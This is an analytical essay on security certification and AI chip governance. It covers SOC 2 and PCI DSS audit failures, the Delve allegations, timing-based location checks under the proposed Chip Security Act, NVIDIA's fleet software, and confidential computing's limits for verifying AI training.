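OpenSSL's module passed the laboratory's tests on many platforms, but a programming error made its version of Dual_EC_DRBG fail whenever anyone tried to use it outside the tests. Nobody had reported the fault by December 2013, so presumably nobody was using it. The sponsor had paid for an entry on a list of validated algorithms and got only that, and the tests weren't thorough enough to reveal that the code didn't work.

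### When a fix invalidates the certificate

A FIPS 140 certificate applies to an exact version of a module. If the vendor fixes a flaw, it generally has to resubmit the new version for testing and review before federal customers can treat it as validated. By 2023, modules were waiting more than a year in NIST's queue. A vendor that fixes its module every three months and waits a year for each validation would always be selling customers who require validation a version four updates old.

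Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's validations, titled a blog post about this "Secure or Compliant, Pick One". Infineon had the same difficulty with EUCLEAK. It had written a corrected library by the time Roche published his findings, but as far as Roche knew, it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Yubico, which makes YubiKeys, had already moved new devices to its own library, but it could not update old ones because it deliberately makes their firmware unchangeable.

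Retesting is useful because a small change can make a secure product insecure. In 2006, a developer of the Linux distribution Debian altered OpenSSL to silence a warning from a debugging tool. For almost two years, Debian machines generated keys from such a small set of possibilities that an attacker could list them all. An expert review of the change might have prevented this. NIST has since introduced a quicker route for fixes to publicly known flaws, which seems better than either a full retest or none. But a vendor that finds a flaw nobody else knows about still has a financial reason to leave it unfixed until the next scheduled validation.

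### Compliant until the breach

Heartland Payment Systems, an American company that processed card payments, passed its PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it announced that intruders had been stealing card data, a theft eventually estimated to involve around 130 million cards. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, said the assessors' audits had been "of no value whatsoever". Assessors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and thieves began collecting data from 40 million cards that November.

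Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach. A Visa executive said in March 2009 that no breached company had yet been "found to be in compliance" at the time of its breach. If investigators look hard enough after a breach, they will nearly always find a rule that somebody broke, so a breach almost never counts as a failure of the standard. This is an example of the unfalsifiable claims Herley describes.

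Visa may still have been literally right. Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments, reported that only 28% of the organisations it examined in 2019 were still fully compliant when assessors checked between annual validations. A customer can therefore infer very little from a certificate about compliance during the rest of the year.

### The allegations against Delve

The start-up Delve, which reached a valuation of $300 million, sold software that it said would get companies through SOC 2 and other audits in days. In March 2026 one of its customers, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver, accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself and having willing audit firms sign them. The accusation, made in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), relied on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports.

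The same sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. Some drafts contained finished test results and a favourable opinion before the client had described its own system. All 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of time, stated that the client had suffered no security incidents, made no significant staff changes and lost no customers in that period. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 would do so is about one in 600,000.

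Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company gives clients only a draft report, and that independent auditors then test the controls and issue the final version. Delve attributes the similar wording to standard templates and says that the ready-made board minutes DeepDelver called fake evidence were starting points for clients to edit. DeepDelver had anticipated the argument about drafts, and had compared some of them with the final reports on clients' websites and found that only the auditor's signature differed.

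About two weeks later Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers for the inconvenience and admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he offered free repeat audits, said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halted all automation that touched the auditors' work. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen data and mixed it with fabricated claims in a smear campaign.

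Kaushik's statement confirms that the spreadsheet came from Delve, and the company agrees that it supplied draft reports and templates. According to Hills, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including the AI coding company Lovable were moving to competitors. None of this proves that the auditors signed without testing anything, or that Delve meant to deceive anyone. Standard templates could easily explain identical descriptions of controls, but they explain identical findings about what happened at 259 companies much less well.

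DeepDelver also admits that clients played a part in this. Delve first asked for $15,000. When DeepDelver's company threatened to go elsewhere, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have been paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver's company then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. It also published a web page listing protections it didn't have, and used the page to close deals.

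The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets the rules for SOC 2, responded through peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects another's work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs may now compare about five of a firm's reports, since copying is hard to spot in one. If the risk assessments and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably find that the work broke professional standards. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also lists the hours spent on a SOC 2 audit as a risk factor. These checks are sensible and cheap, but an accounting firm generally chooses and pays its own peer reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as the auditor. Experiments in other industries suggest that auditors report more problems when the company they audit doesn't pay them.

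### Evidence that standards help

A standard can set a useful minimum even if many companies do no more than meet it. Before PCI DSS, some shops kept full card numbers and security codes they didn't need, and the card companies' rules gave them a strong reason to stop. A small company with no security staff may also learn what to do from a checklist. The software that accountants complain about can replace dozens of screenshots with a direct connection to the client's systems, which should leave an honest auditor more time for judgement.

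The British government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its scheme for basic precautions, make 92% fewer insurance claims. But firms that get certified were probably more careful to begin with, which would explain part of the difference. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' security questionnaires with their claims and found that hardening, which means removing unnecessary software and insecure settings, had the strongest link to fewer claims. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helped only where companies applied it to all their important accounts, which a yes-or-no checklist would not show.

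The best-designed study of certification itself is probably *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018) by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson. The US government was paying hospitals to adopt electronic records if they attested that they met a list of requirements, including an analysis of their security risks. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that hadn't, and compared how the number of data breaches changed in each group. As in Zhang's study of album sales, comparing changes keeps lasting differences between the groups, such as more careful managers, from distorting the result.

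Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term and later fell. Some of the early rise may reflect better detection, since a hospital that has just reviewed its security is more likely to notice a lost laptop. Attestation had no measured effect on deliberate breaches by insiders. The results suggest that certification does some good, mostly against carelessness and outside attacks, and that part of the effect fades.

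Researchers could measure this because hospitals lose data often and US law requires them to report large breaches. Known thefts of AI model weights are too rare for a similar study of AI datacenters.

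## How a legal mandate creates sellers: location checks on AI chips

Companies buy SOC 2 reports because their customers ask for them. Hardly any private customer asks for a location check on an AI chip, since the owner of a datacenter already knows where its chips are. The US government would like to know too, but it isn't the owner's customer. A law that made the check a condition of export would create a market for it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would set that condition for the most advanced AI chips. Congress was still negotiating the bill in November 2026, but by then location companies were campaigning for it and NVIDIA had a tool in use.

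### What a reply time proves

A timing check adds a clock to the signed challenge that proves a chip's identity. A server at a known place starts the clock when it sends the challenge and stops it when the signature arrives. If the exchange takes time T and signals travel at speed v, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ vT/2

because the signal has to make the journey twice. In optical fibre, v is about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

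Suppose a company says its chips are in Malaysia, and one of them answers a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, a signal can travel 800 kilometres in that time, there and back, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres from Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is within that distance, but China is far beyond it. Hainan, the large island off China's southern coast, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 26.

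Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, at close to the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Nothing can carry a message faster than light, so a regulator who wants a limit that no equipment could beat should use that speed. At that speed, the chip in the example must be within 600 kilometres, and a reply from Hainan would take at least about 13 milliseconds.

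| Reply time | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

A slow reply proves very little, because an answer that takes 25 milliseconds might come from Hainan, or from Kuala Lumpur over a busy network. GeoComply lists causes of delay such as cables that go round mountains, congestion, and the datacenter's own equipment. These only add time, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

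The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 8 milliseconds, the delay from a chip in the next room is consistent with a distance of up to 800 kilometres. The server could subtract the 8 milliseconds, but then a smuggler who made the chip sign in 3 would gain 5 milliseconds, enough to hide 500 kilometres. Leaving the signing time in is safer, though it makes the circle larger.

A smuggler might leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to reply in place of a chip in China. That computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it has to forward each challenge to China and wait for the signature, which takes at least as long as a direct reply from the chip. Adding servers also helps, because each server's timing places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. GeoComply suggests that the servers also time each other, so that nobody can tamper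 with one unnoticed.

Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals often can't get through a datacenter's walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of timing checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News. A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. Timing checks can easily distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but they can't identify a building, and might not even distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in a Malaysian datacenter just across the strait.

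### What it leaves open

A quick reply shows where a chip was at one moment, but not what it is computing or who is using it. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and all of them will pass the check. The Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access, which NVIDIA says it is now applying worldwide.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit in servers within opaque layers of infrastructure, and that a chip's location means little without this context. The article is right about the need for context, as the rental example shows, but its feasibility objection is less persuasive against the Act, which would require only occasional verification.

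Smugglers can also easily avoid a timing check by keeping the chip from responding. A chip in China whose owner blocks its connection looks the same as one that has broken down, is still in its crate, or is in a datacenter kept offline for security. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was using thousands of banned NVIDIA chips. According to that report, which GeoComply cites, the chips first went into datacenters outside China. After they passed inspection by server makers, someone dismantled them and shipped them to China. Regular timing checks would have shown fairly soon that those chips had stopped responding, but an inspector would still have had to visit to find out why.

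False alarms therefore matter as much as the physics. Suppose a million chips have been exported and smugglers have taken 5,000 of them. In a given month, 2% of the other 995,000 also fail to answer, for reasons such as repairs and network faults. The regulator then has 24,900 silent chips, of which only one in five was smuggled. If it waits another month and nine-tenths of the legitimate ones start answering again, 6,990 are still silent, and 72% of those were smuggled. Waiting makes the leads much better, but it gives the smugglers two months to hide the evidence.

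Some engineers would instead have chips check on each other. One person interviewed by Semiconductor Engineering described systems that regularly confirm they are still near their neighbours, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group together. This method reveals less about the owner, but it would miss an entire cluster shipped to China unless something else established the cluster's location.

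### The campaign for the Act

GeoComply published its paper in February 2026 with the American Security Fund, a non-profit that campaigns for American technological superiority. By then the bill had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House. The paper's most revealing argument compares export controls on chips to financial sanctions. US law bars companies from providing online financial services to people in certain countries, and the Treasury's sanctions office recommends using location data to comply. According to GeoComply, that office and other agencies have fined financial institutions billions of dollars over five years for serving people in such places. These rules give banks and cryptocurrency exchanges a strong reason to buy location checks. GeoComply, which says it works in highly regulated sectors, would like export law to create the same demand for location checks on chips.

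In June 2026 six companies that sell tracking technology signed a letter supporting the Act. They stand to gain customers, so their support is weak evidence that the checks work. But the case for the checks didn't begin with vendors, and groups with nothing to sell also support them. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, argues that timing checks can work at scale with security features the chips already have. In 2024, before the bill existed, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found software-only timing checks feasible and relatively cheap. It recommended that chip designers try them first on the chips most at risk of smuggling.

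The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's own staff had been much more confident in private. He said their reaction during technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

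Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection isn't neutral, but it fits other evidence. Before the bill was introduced, he told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The association's statement might also be sincere, since the association represents many companies and some of them may make chips without NVIDIA's security features. If so, the market leader would find a mandate easiest to meet, and NVIDIA had less to fear from the technical requirement than its trade group implied in its letter.

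### What successive drafts would accept

A company that has to comply with the Act will usually pick the cheapest method the law allows, so the list of acceptable methods determines which products anyone can sell.

The 2025 Senate bill required advanced chips to carry "chip security mechanisms" before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server and software authentication as possible mechanisms. The U.S. House's July 2025 draft, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), added an explicit list and doubled the time allowed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version in March 2026. In June, Representative Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding a further revision to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

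| Version | What the chip's safeguard must achieve | Deadline after enactment | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Location verification | 180 days | No fixed list |
| July 2025 | Location verification | One year | On-site audits or inventories; certifications by US companies; timing checks through a trusted server; others that establish location "with significant confidence" |
| March 2026 | Reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable | One year | On-site audits, timing checks and other options |
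| June 2026 | The same, as far as it fits the Commerce Department's own recommendations | One year | As in July 2025, plus combinations of methods; statements may also come from other companies that the department considers reliable |

Company certifications (the June text calls them "attestations", though they come from the company, not the chip) are useful mainly to large American cloud companies. A company that runs its own datacenter in Malaysia could certify that it controls the chips throughout their use, repair and disposal, and would then need no timing service. Datacenters that stay offline could use audits. These exceptions are sensible, but each reduces the number of customers for GeoComply and its competitors.

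The drafts call for "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording doesn't require surprise visits, so a company could rearrange its chips before the inspector came. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, and the Commerce Department could address it in its regulations. Rehman also assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines, but the July 2025 draft already contained the one-year deadline, eight months before the association's letter. The letter can't have caused that change, though chipmakers may have lobbied earlier.

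Other changes made the bill easier on chipmakers. Foster had originally planned rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Huizenga's amendment states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The July 2025 draft would have obliged the department to require improved safeguards if it judged them appropriate, but under the June 2026 text it only "may" do so. The department could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers were insufficient. The list of methods that the department would have to study no longer includes workload verification.

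Since the amendment rules out new hardware, any timing check would have to use keys already in the chips. That saves years of redesign. It also means every seller of timing checks would depend on the chipmakers' roots of trust, as Lucid already does.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. On 12 November the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that consensus was growing for limits on chip exports to China, and Republicans were trying to add such limits to the bill, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The Act was one of at least four chip bills under discussion. Rehman reported that, as of 18 November, negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

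### Why NVIDIA made its tool compulsory

In May 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Fortune, he said a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would put one in a backpack. Prosecutors have since charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. The servers allegedly went to a pass-through company that redirected them to China.

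In December 2025, NVIDIA announced its fleet software as an optional way to keep GPUs running. In the announcement, it said the software would reveal hot spots, failing parts and wasted electricity, but did not mention smuggling. It also stressed that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. NVIDIA had reason to be careful, because four months earlier China's internet regulator had summoned the company over claims that its H20 chips could track their location (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

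But Reuters reported at about the same time that the software could estimate a chip's country from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. NVIDIA's technical introduction describes "compute zones", groups of machines that the customer has enrolled under the same physical or cloud location, but it doesn't describe a delay test. A zone's location seems to be entered by the customer rather than measured. An export inspector should find out whether the location in a report was measured or entered, since a smuggler could enter a false one.

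Customers liked the maintenance features. Lambda and IREN, which run AI datacenters, tried the software early, and Lambda's chief scientist praised its alerts and reports. But maintenance doesn't explain why NVIDIA made the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds in particular, since GPUs in American datacenters overheat too. The requirement covers the customers who worry export officials. It also came very late. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 12 November, Huang resigned amid reports of an affair with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the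 underlying facts remain in question, but lawmakers immediately connected the reported affair with chip smuggling. The board set up a committee on national security and export controls, and reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. NVIDIA announced the wider requirement on 30 November, a day before his meetings with Congress began, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

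The scandal can't have started the change, because the partner rule in Southeast Asia came first. New Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore were probably one cause of the change. But the scandal very likely explains the speed and breadth of the November announcement. No law yet required NVIDIA to do any of this, so the threat of a mandate was enough to make it act.

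NVIDIA is paid for a chip whether the chip stays in Malaysia or goes on to China, which helps explain the delay. Suppose a chipmaker would lose $2 billion a year in sales if a location check stopped smuggling, and Congress is considering export limits that would cost it $10 billion. If adopting the check makes those limits 5 percentage points less likely, the expected benefit is $500 million and the company is better off without the check. If a scandal makes the limits so likely that the check would reduce their probability by 30 points, the expected benefit is $3 billion and the company adopts it, even though the amount of smuggling hasn't changed.

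These numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the lost sales, because when chips are scarce another customer will usually buy what the smuggler would have bought. But they still show that, even under a mandate, NVIDIA would do best with a check that satisfies Congress but catches few smugglers, because it would avoid the limits and keep the sales. That incentive can influence which improvements get funded even if NVIDIA doesn't intend it to.

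### What the checks cost, and who should run them

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It later estimated that the timing servers alone would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the first system was much smaller. At $25,000 a year per server, $1 million would cover only ten servers for four years, with nothing left for software.

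CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) is more cautious about the cost, calling it "feasible but non-trivial". It considers a larger system, in which inspectors visit datacenters to follow up leads from timing checks. Sending people to Malaysia to count GPUs costs far more than servers, and GeoComply itself describes the export bureau, BIS, as chronically understaffed.

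Neither estimate is large compared with the price of the chips. Even if $12.5 million a year were spread over only the 100,000 or so GPUs that Fleet Intelligence now covers, the network would cost $125 a year per GPU, and a single GPU sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Cost is therefore a poor argument against the servers, though it could be a better one against carrying out enough inspections to follow up every lead.

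Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET conclude that combining timing checks with inspections is the most robust and feasible approach, better than inventory software or inspections by mail or video. The combination would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But they also write that the limitations are significant and have received too little attention. They recommend that BIS initially let each company choose its own method and settle on one only after a period of testing.

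Their most important recommendation for the market is that a third party certified by BIS should run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. They also want a single organisation to know where each chip should be and check that it is there, even after the chip changes hands. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted outsiders. NVIDIA already checks the identity of its own chips, and if Reuters was right about the timing, it runs the servers as well. A report of missing chips could embarrass one of NVIDIA's customers and bring the company more trouble in Congress.

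An independent operator would remove the most obvious conflict of interest but would create another if the chipmakers chose and paid it. An operator that reported many missing chips might lose the contract, just as a strict SOC 2 auditor might lose clients. BIS could avoid this by appointing the operator itself and paying it from a fixed fee on each exported chip.

Huizenga's amendment refers to a "trusted landmark server" but doesn't define "trusted", and how BIS interprets the word matters a great deal to the specialist firms. If BIS accepts NVIDIA's servers, GeoComply would be competing with a free product that many customers must install anyway. If BIS insists on an outside operator, the firms that signed the June letter might have a protected market. Even then, the servers alone would be a small business at $12.5 million a year. An annual fee of $100 on each of a million chips would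 bring in $100 million a year, so a specialist firm would prefer to charge by the chip.

### Too many checks or too few?

Location checks still look underbuilt in December 2026, though less so than a year ago. NVIDIA has built the signed proof of identity and the dashboard, which also help it sell and maintain chips. The parts useful only for catching smugglers are further behind.

The biggest gap is the lack of a complete list of where each chip should be. Suppose NVIDIA's chips reach a Malaysian company through two distributors and a server maker. If 7,000 of them report from Malaysia, nothing looks wrong unless someone knows that the company received 10,000. IAPS recommended combining timing checks with a central chip registry for this kind of reason. Huizenga's amendment would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of each chip's location and current user.

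Recent cases described by Epoch AI show how much the registry would add. Bloomberg's reporting suggested that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian datacenters than it had imported from NVIDIA. A timing check would have confirmed the location of the chips that were there, but only a comparison with the import records would have revealed the shortfall. In the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly went through a company that was just passing them on. NVIDIA's new rule applies to neoclouds, so a company like that might never have had to install the software.

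NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which should catch some of this. Its identity check doesn't work on the older Hopper chips, but that has mattered less since January 2026, when the US government began allowing sales of the Hopper-generation H200 to some Chinese customers. The check does cover the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, which were still under a complete ban when GeoComply published its paper.

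Smuggling seems large enough to justify spending more. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smuggled chips provided up to 40% of China's capacity for training AI models, though the true share could be far lower. But suppose the servers cost $12.5 million a year, 50 inspectors cost another $15 million, and society gains only five cents for each dollar's worth of chips kept from smugglers. The system would then pay for itself by stopping $550 million worth of chips a year, which is less than a quarter of the alleged Supermicro shipments.

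The calculation assumes that a check stops smuggling instead of diverting it to chips or countries outside the system. Nobody has tested that yet, and CSET's proposed trial period would be a good time to do so. If inspectors followed up several hundred leads and found nearly all the chips where they belonged, BIS would do better to spend its money on investigating resellers than on more servers.

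## What confidential computing on AI chips protects and what it leaves out

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what it is computing. Confidential computing is the closest product on sale to a check on the computing itself, because a GPU in confidential mode already signs statements about the software it runs. Customers buy it to protect their own data. But it is designed to stop outsiders from learning about a job, and a regulator who wants to learn about the job is also an outsider.

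### How a confidential job runs

Suppose a hospital rents an NVIDIA H100 in the cloud to run an AI model on patients' records. Normally the cloud company's hypervisor, the program that divides a server among customers, can read everything in the server's and GPU's memory. With confidential computing, the hospital's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the main processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has.

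The GPU needs similar protection, and *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how it works. The cloud company switches the GPU into confidential mode and resets it. The GPU blocks all access to its memory until its firmware has erased any data the last customer left there, and it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It also closes the maintenance channels that technicians use to inspect a working GPU, except for anonymous health reports.

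The hospital's virtual machine then loads NVIDIA's driver, which sets up a shared secret key with the GPU through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. This method gives two parties the same secret key even if others can read their messages. Gu and colleagues found that all the keys protecting the hospital's data derive from this secret.

Encryption alone wouldn't tell the hospital that it had reached a real GPU in the right mode, so the virtual machine also asks for an attestation report. The GPU signs its measurements and a fresh random number with an attestation key that it generates at each full reset. The chip's permanent identity key vouches for the attestation key, and NVIDIA's certificates vouch for the identity key. (NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software doesn't support attestation on the H100, but the chip has offered it for confidential computing since 2023.)

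As with Fleet Intelligence, an NVIDIA service can check the report for the customer. The service also looks for revoked certificates, stores each random number for 24 hours and rejects a second report that reuses the number for the same chip. A hospital that keeps its machines offline can run the checks itself, but it might miss a recent revocation. The main processor signs a separate report on the virtual machine, and that signature traces back to Intel or AMD. The hospital therefore has to trust NVIDIA and the processor's maker instead of the cloud company.

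The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory, so the two exchange data through an unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer. The virtual machine encrypts a batch of records and puts it there. The GPU copies the batch, decrypts it, runs the model, encrypts the results and puts them in the buffer. The hypervisor can access the buffer but can't decrypt its contents.

Each message carries a tag computed with the secret key, so decryption fails if anyone has altered the message. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so if someone records a message and sends it again later, it won't decrypt because the count has changed. At the end of the job, the GPU wipes its keys and memory.

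According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, so a job that used several GPUs had to send traffic between them through the host computer. At the time, only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered the H100 with confidential computing in production. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* confirms that the newer Blackwell chips do encrypt the links, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack of its Vera Rubin chips.

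### Which attackers the vendors exclude

Confidential computing on AI chips protects a tenant from other tenants and from the cloud operator. NVIDIA treats the host operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted. According to NVIDIA's documentation, AI labs that rent entire servers can buy a version in which they trust their own host software and administrators but not the owner of the infrastructure.

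A newer design also treats the customer as a possible threat, as film studios treated owners of DVD players. AI labs usually protect their models by keeping them in the cloud and selling access. But many companies would rather process sensitive data on machines they control, and NVIDIA adds that heavy users want to avoid per-use charges. In NVIDIA's design for these companies, the lab sends an encrypted model and releases the key only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA says this protects the model from "the infrastructure, data owner and platform operator", which includes the company that houses the machine.

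In 2025, university teams defeated leading confidential computing products through physical access to the machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research doesn't change the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD announced no fixes in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) for the same reason, and in October it gave another team the same answer. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* lists NVIDIA's product with Intel's and AMD's among those that entire industries rely on. NVIDIA's 2023 threat model covered "basic" physical attacks but excluded "sophisticated" ones. An attack that needs a specialist laboratory today may need only cheap equipment in a few years, so the boundary between the two categories can move.

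For the hospital, the vendors' answer is reasonable. An attacker would have to get into a guarded datacenter, find the right server and work on it unnoticed. A dishonest administrator at a keyboard is a much more likely threat. The vendors had also published the limits in advance. A lab that puts its model in a customer's server room has more reason to worry, because the customer can work on the machine in private.

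The main attacker a treaty must guard against is one with physical access to the chips, which confidential computing leaves out. If two countries agree to limit the size of the models they train, each will own the chips that the other wants to check. Each country can take its chips to a government laboratory, spend years studying them and choose the people who guard them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes a RAND report's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

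Ansari doesn't think the chips have to be impossible to tamper with. Even a state would struggle to modify thousands of them one at a time, so it may be enough that tampering leaves traces for inspectors to find, as in nuclear safeguards. If a state has altered 100 of its 10,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the alterations are visible. The method works less well if the state has corrupted the chips' design or manufacture, because every chip would then have the same flaw and none would look unusual.

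### Checking what a chip computes

Attestation partly verifies a workload by identifying the software that a machine loaded at launch, but it doesn't measure how much computing that software then did.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and a developer declares a run on 10,000 chips lasting 30 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is

10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵

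or a tenth of the limit. Attestation could confirm that the chips had loaded the declared training program. But if the developer let the same program run for 300 days, it would reach the limit without changing a single measurement.

The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to meter the chip's work. Nertney explains that NVIDIA switches them off in full confidential mode because they could reveal information about a customer's job. Developers can use a special mode that leaves them on, but the customer then loses some secrecy. A chip could in principle keep a private count and publish only a signed total. But NVIDIA built the counters for debugging, and the chip's firmware can access them, so a trustworthy version would need new protection against the chip's owner.

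Another approach is to replay parts of the training. The developer saves snapshots of the model as it learns, and a verifier repeats the training between some consecutive snapshots to check that it produces the later one. If there are 1,000 intervals between snapshots and the developer has falsified 5% of them, a verifier that replays 60 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one false interval, and uses 6% as much computing as the original run. But the verifier needs the model and its training data, which the developer wants to keep secret, so one proposal is to do the replay on computers that both sides trust. Nobody has yet shown that a developer couldn't forge snapshots that pass the test.

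Both methods apply only to runs that the developer declares. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state would also need evidence that its rival had no secret datacenters and had run nothing undeclared in the known ones. They propose six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible workaround for every obstacle they identified, but expect the technical methods to remain easy to evade until there is much more research.

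### Does readiness follow demand?

Ansari's paper sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how ready they are. Some appear in more than one category, because a version that works with cooperative users is easier to build than one that works against a determined state. The table below gives examples. Ansari doesn't ask who would pay, so the last column is an inference from what companies and governments already do.

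| Readiness | Examples | Who already has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; power meters; suspension of cloud accounts | Cloud and datacenter companies, to run their business |
| Deployable now | Site inspections; export controls; rules on reporting large training runs | Governments |
| Near term | Location checks by software; identity checks on cloud customers; commercial attestation | Chipmakers and cloud companies, partly under legal pressure |
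| Needs research | Tamper-resistant meters; proof of training; hardware off-switches | Very few |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several parties sign; limits on networking built into chips | Nobody |

This looks like vendors building what customers want, but technical difficulty could produce the same pattern. A cloud company can read its billing records without new technology, while a meter that resists tampering by a state's engineers would be hard to build even if many customers wanted one. Safeguards that are easy to build but have few buyers, or hard to build but have many, would help distinguish the two explanations.

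Encrypted links between GPUs were difficult to build because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data and customers won't accept much delay. The H100 lacked them, but customers with large models wanted them, and NVIDIA added them in the next generation. This suggests that demand can get a hard problem solved within a few years.

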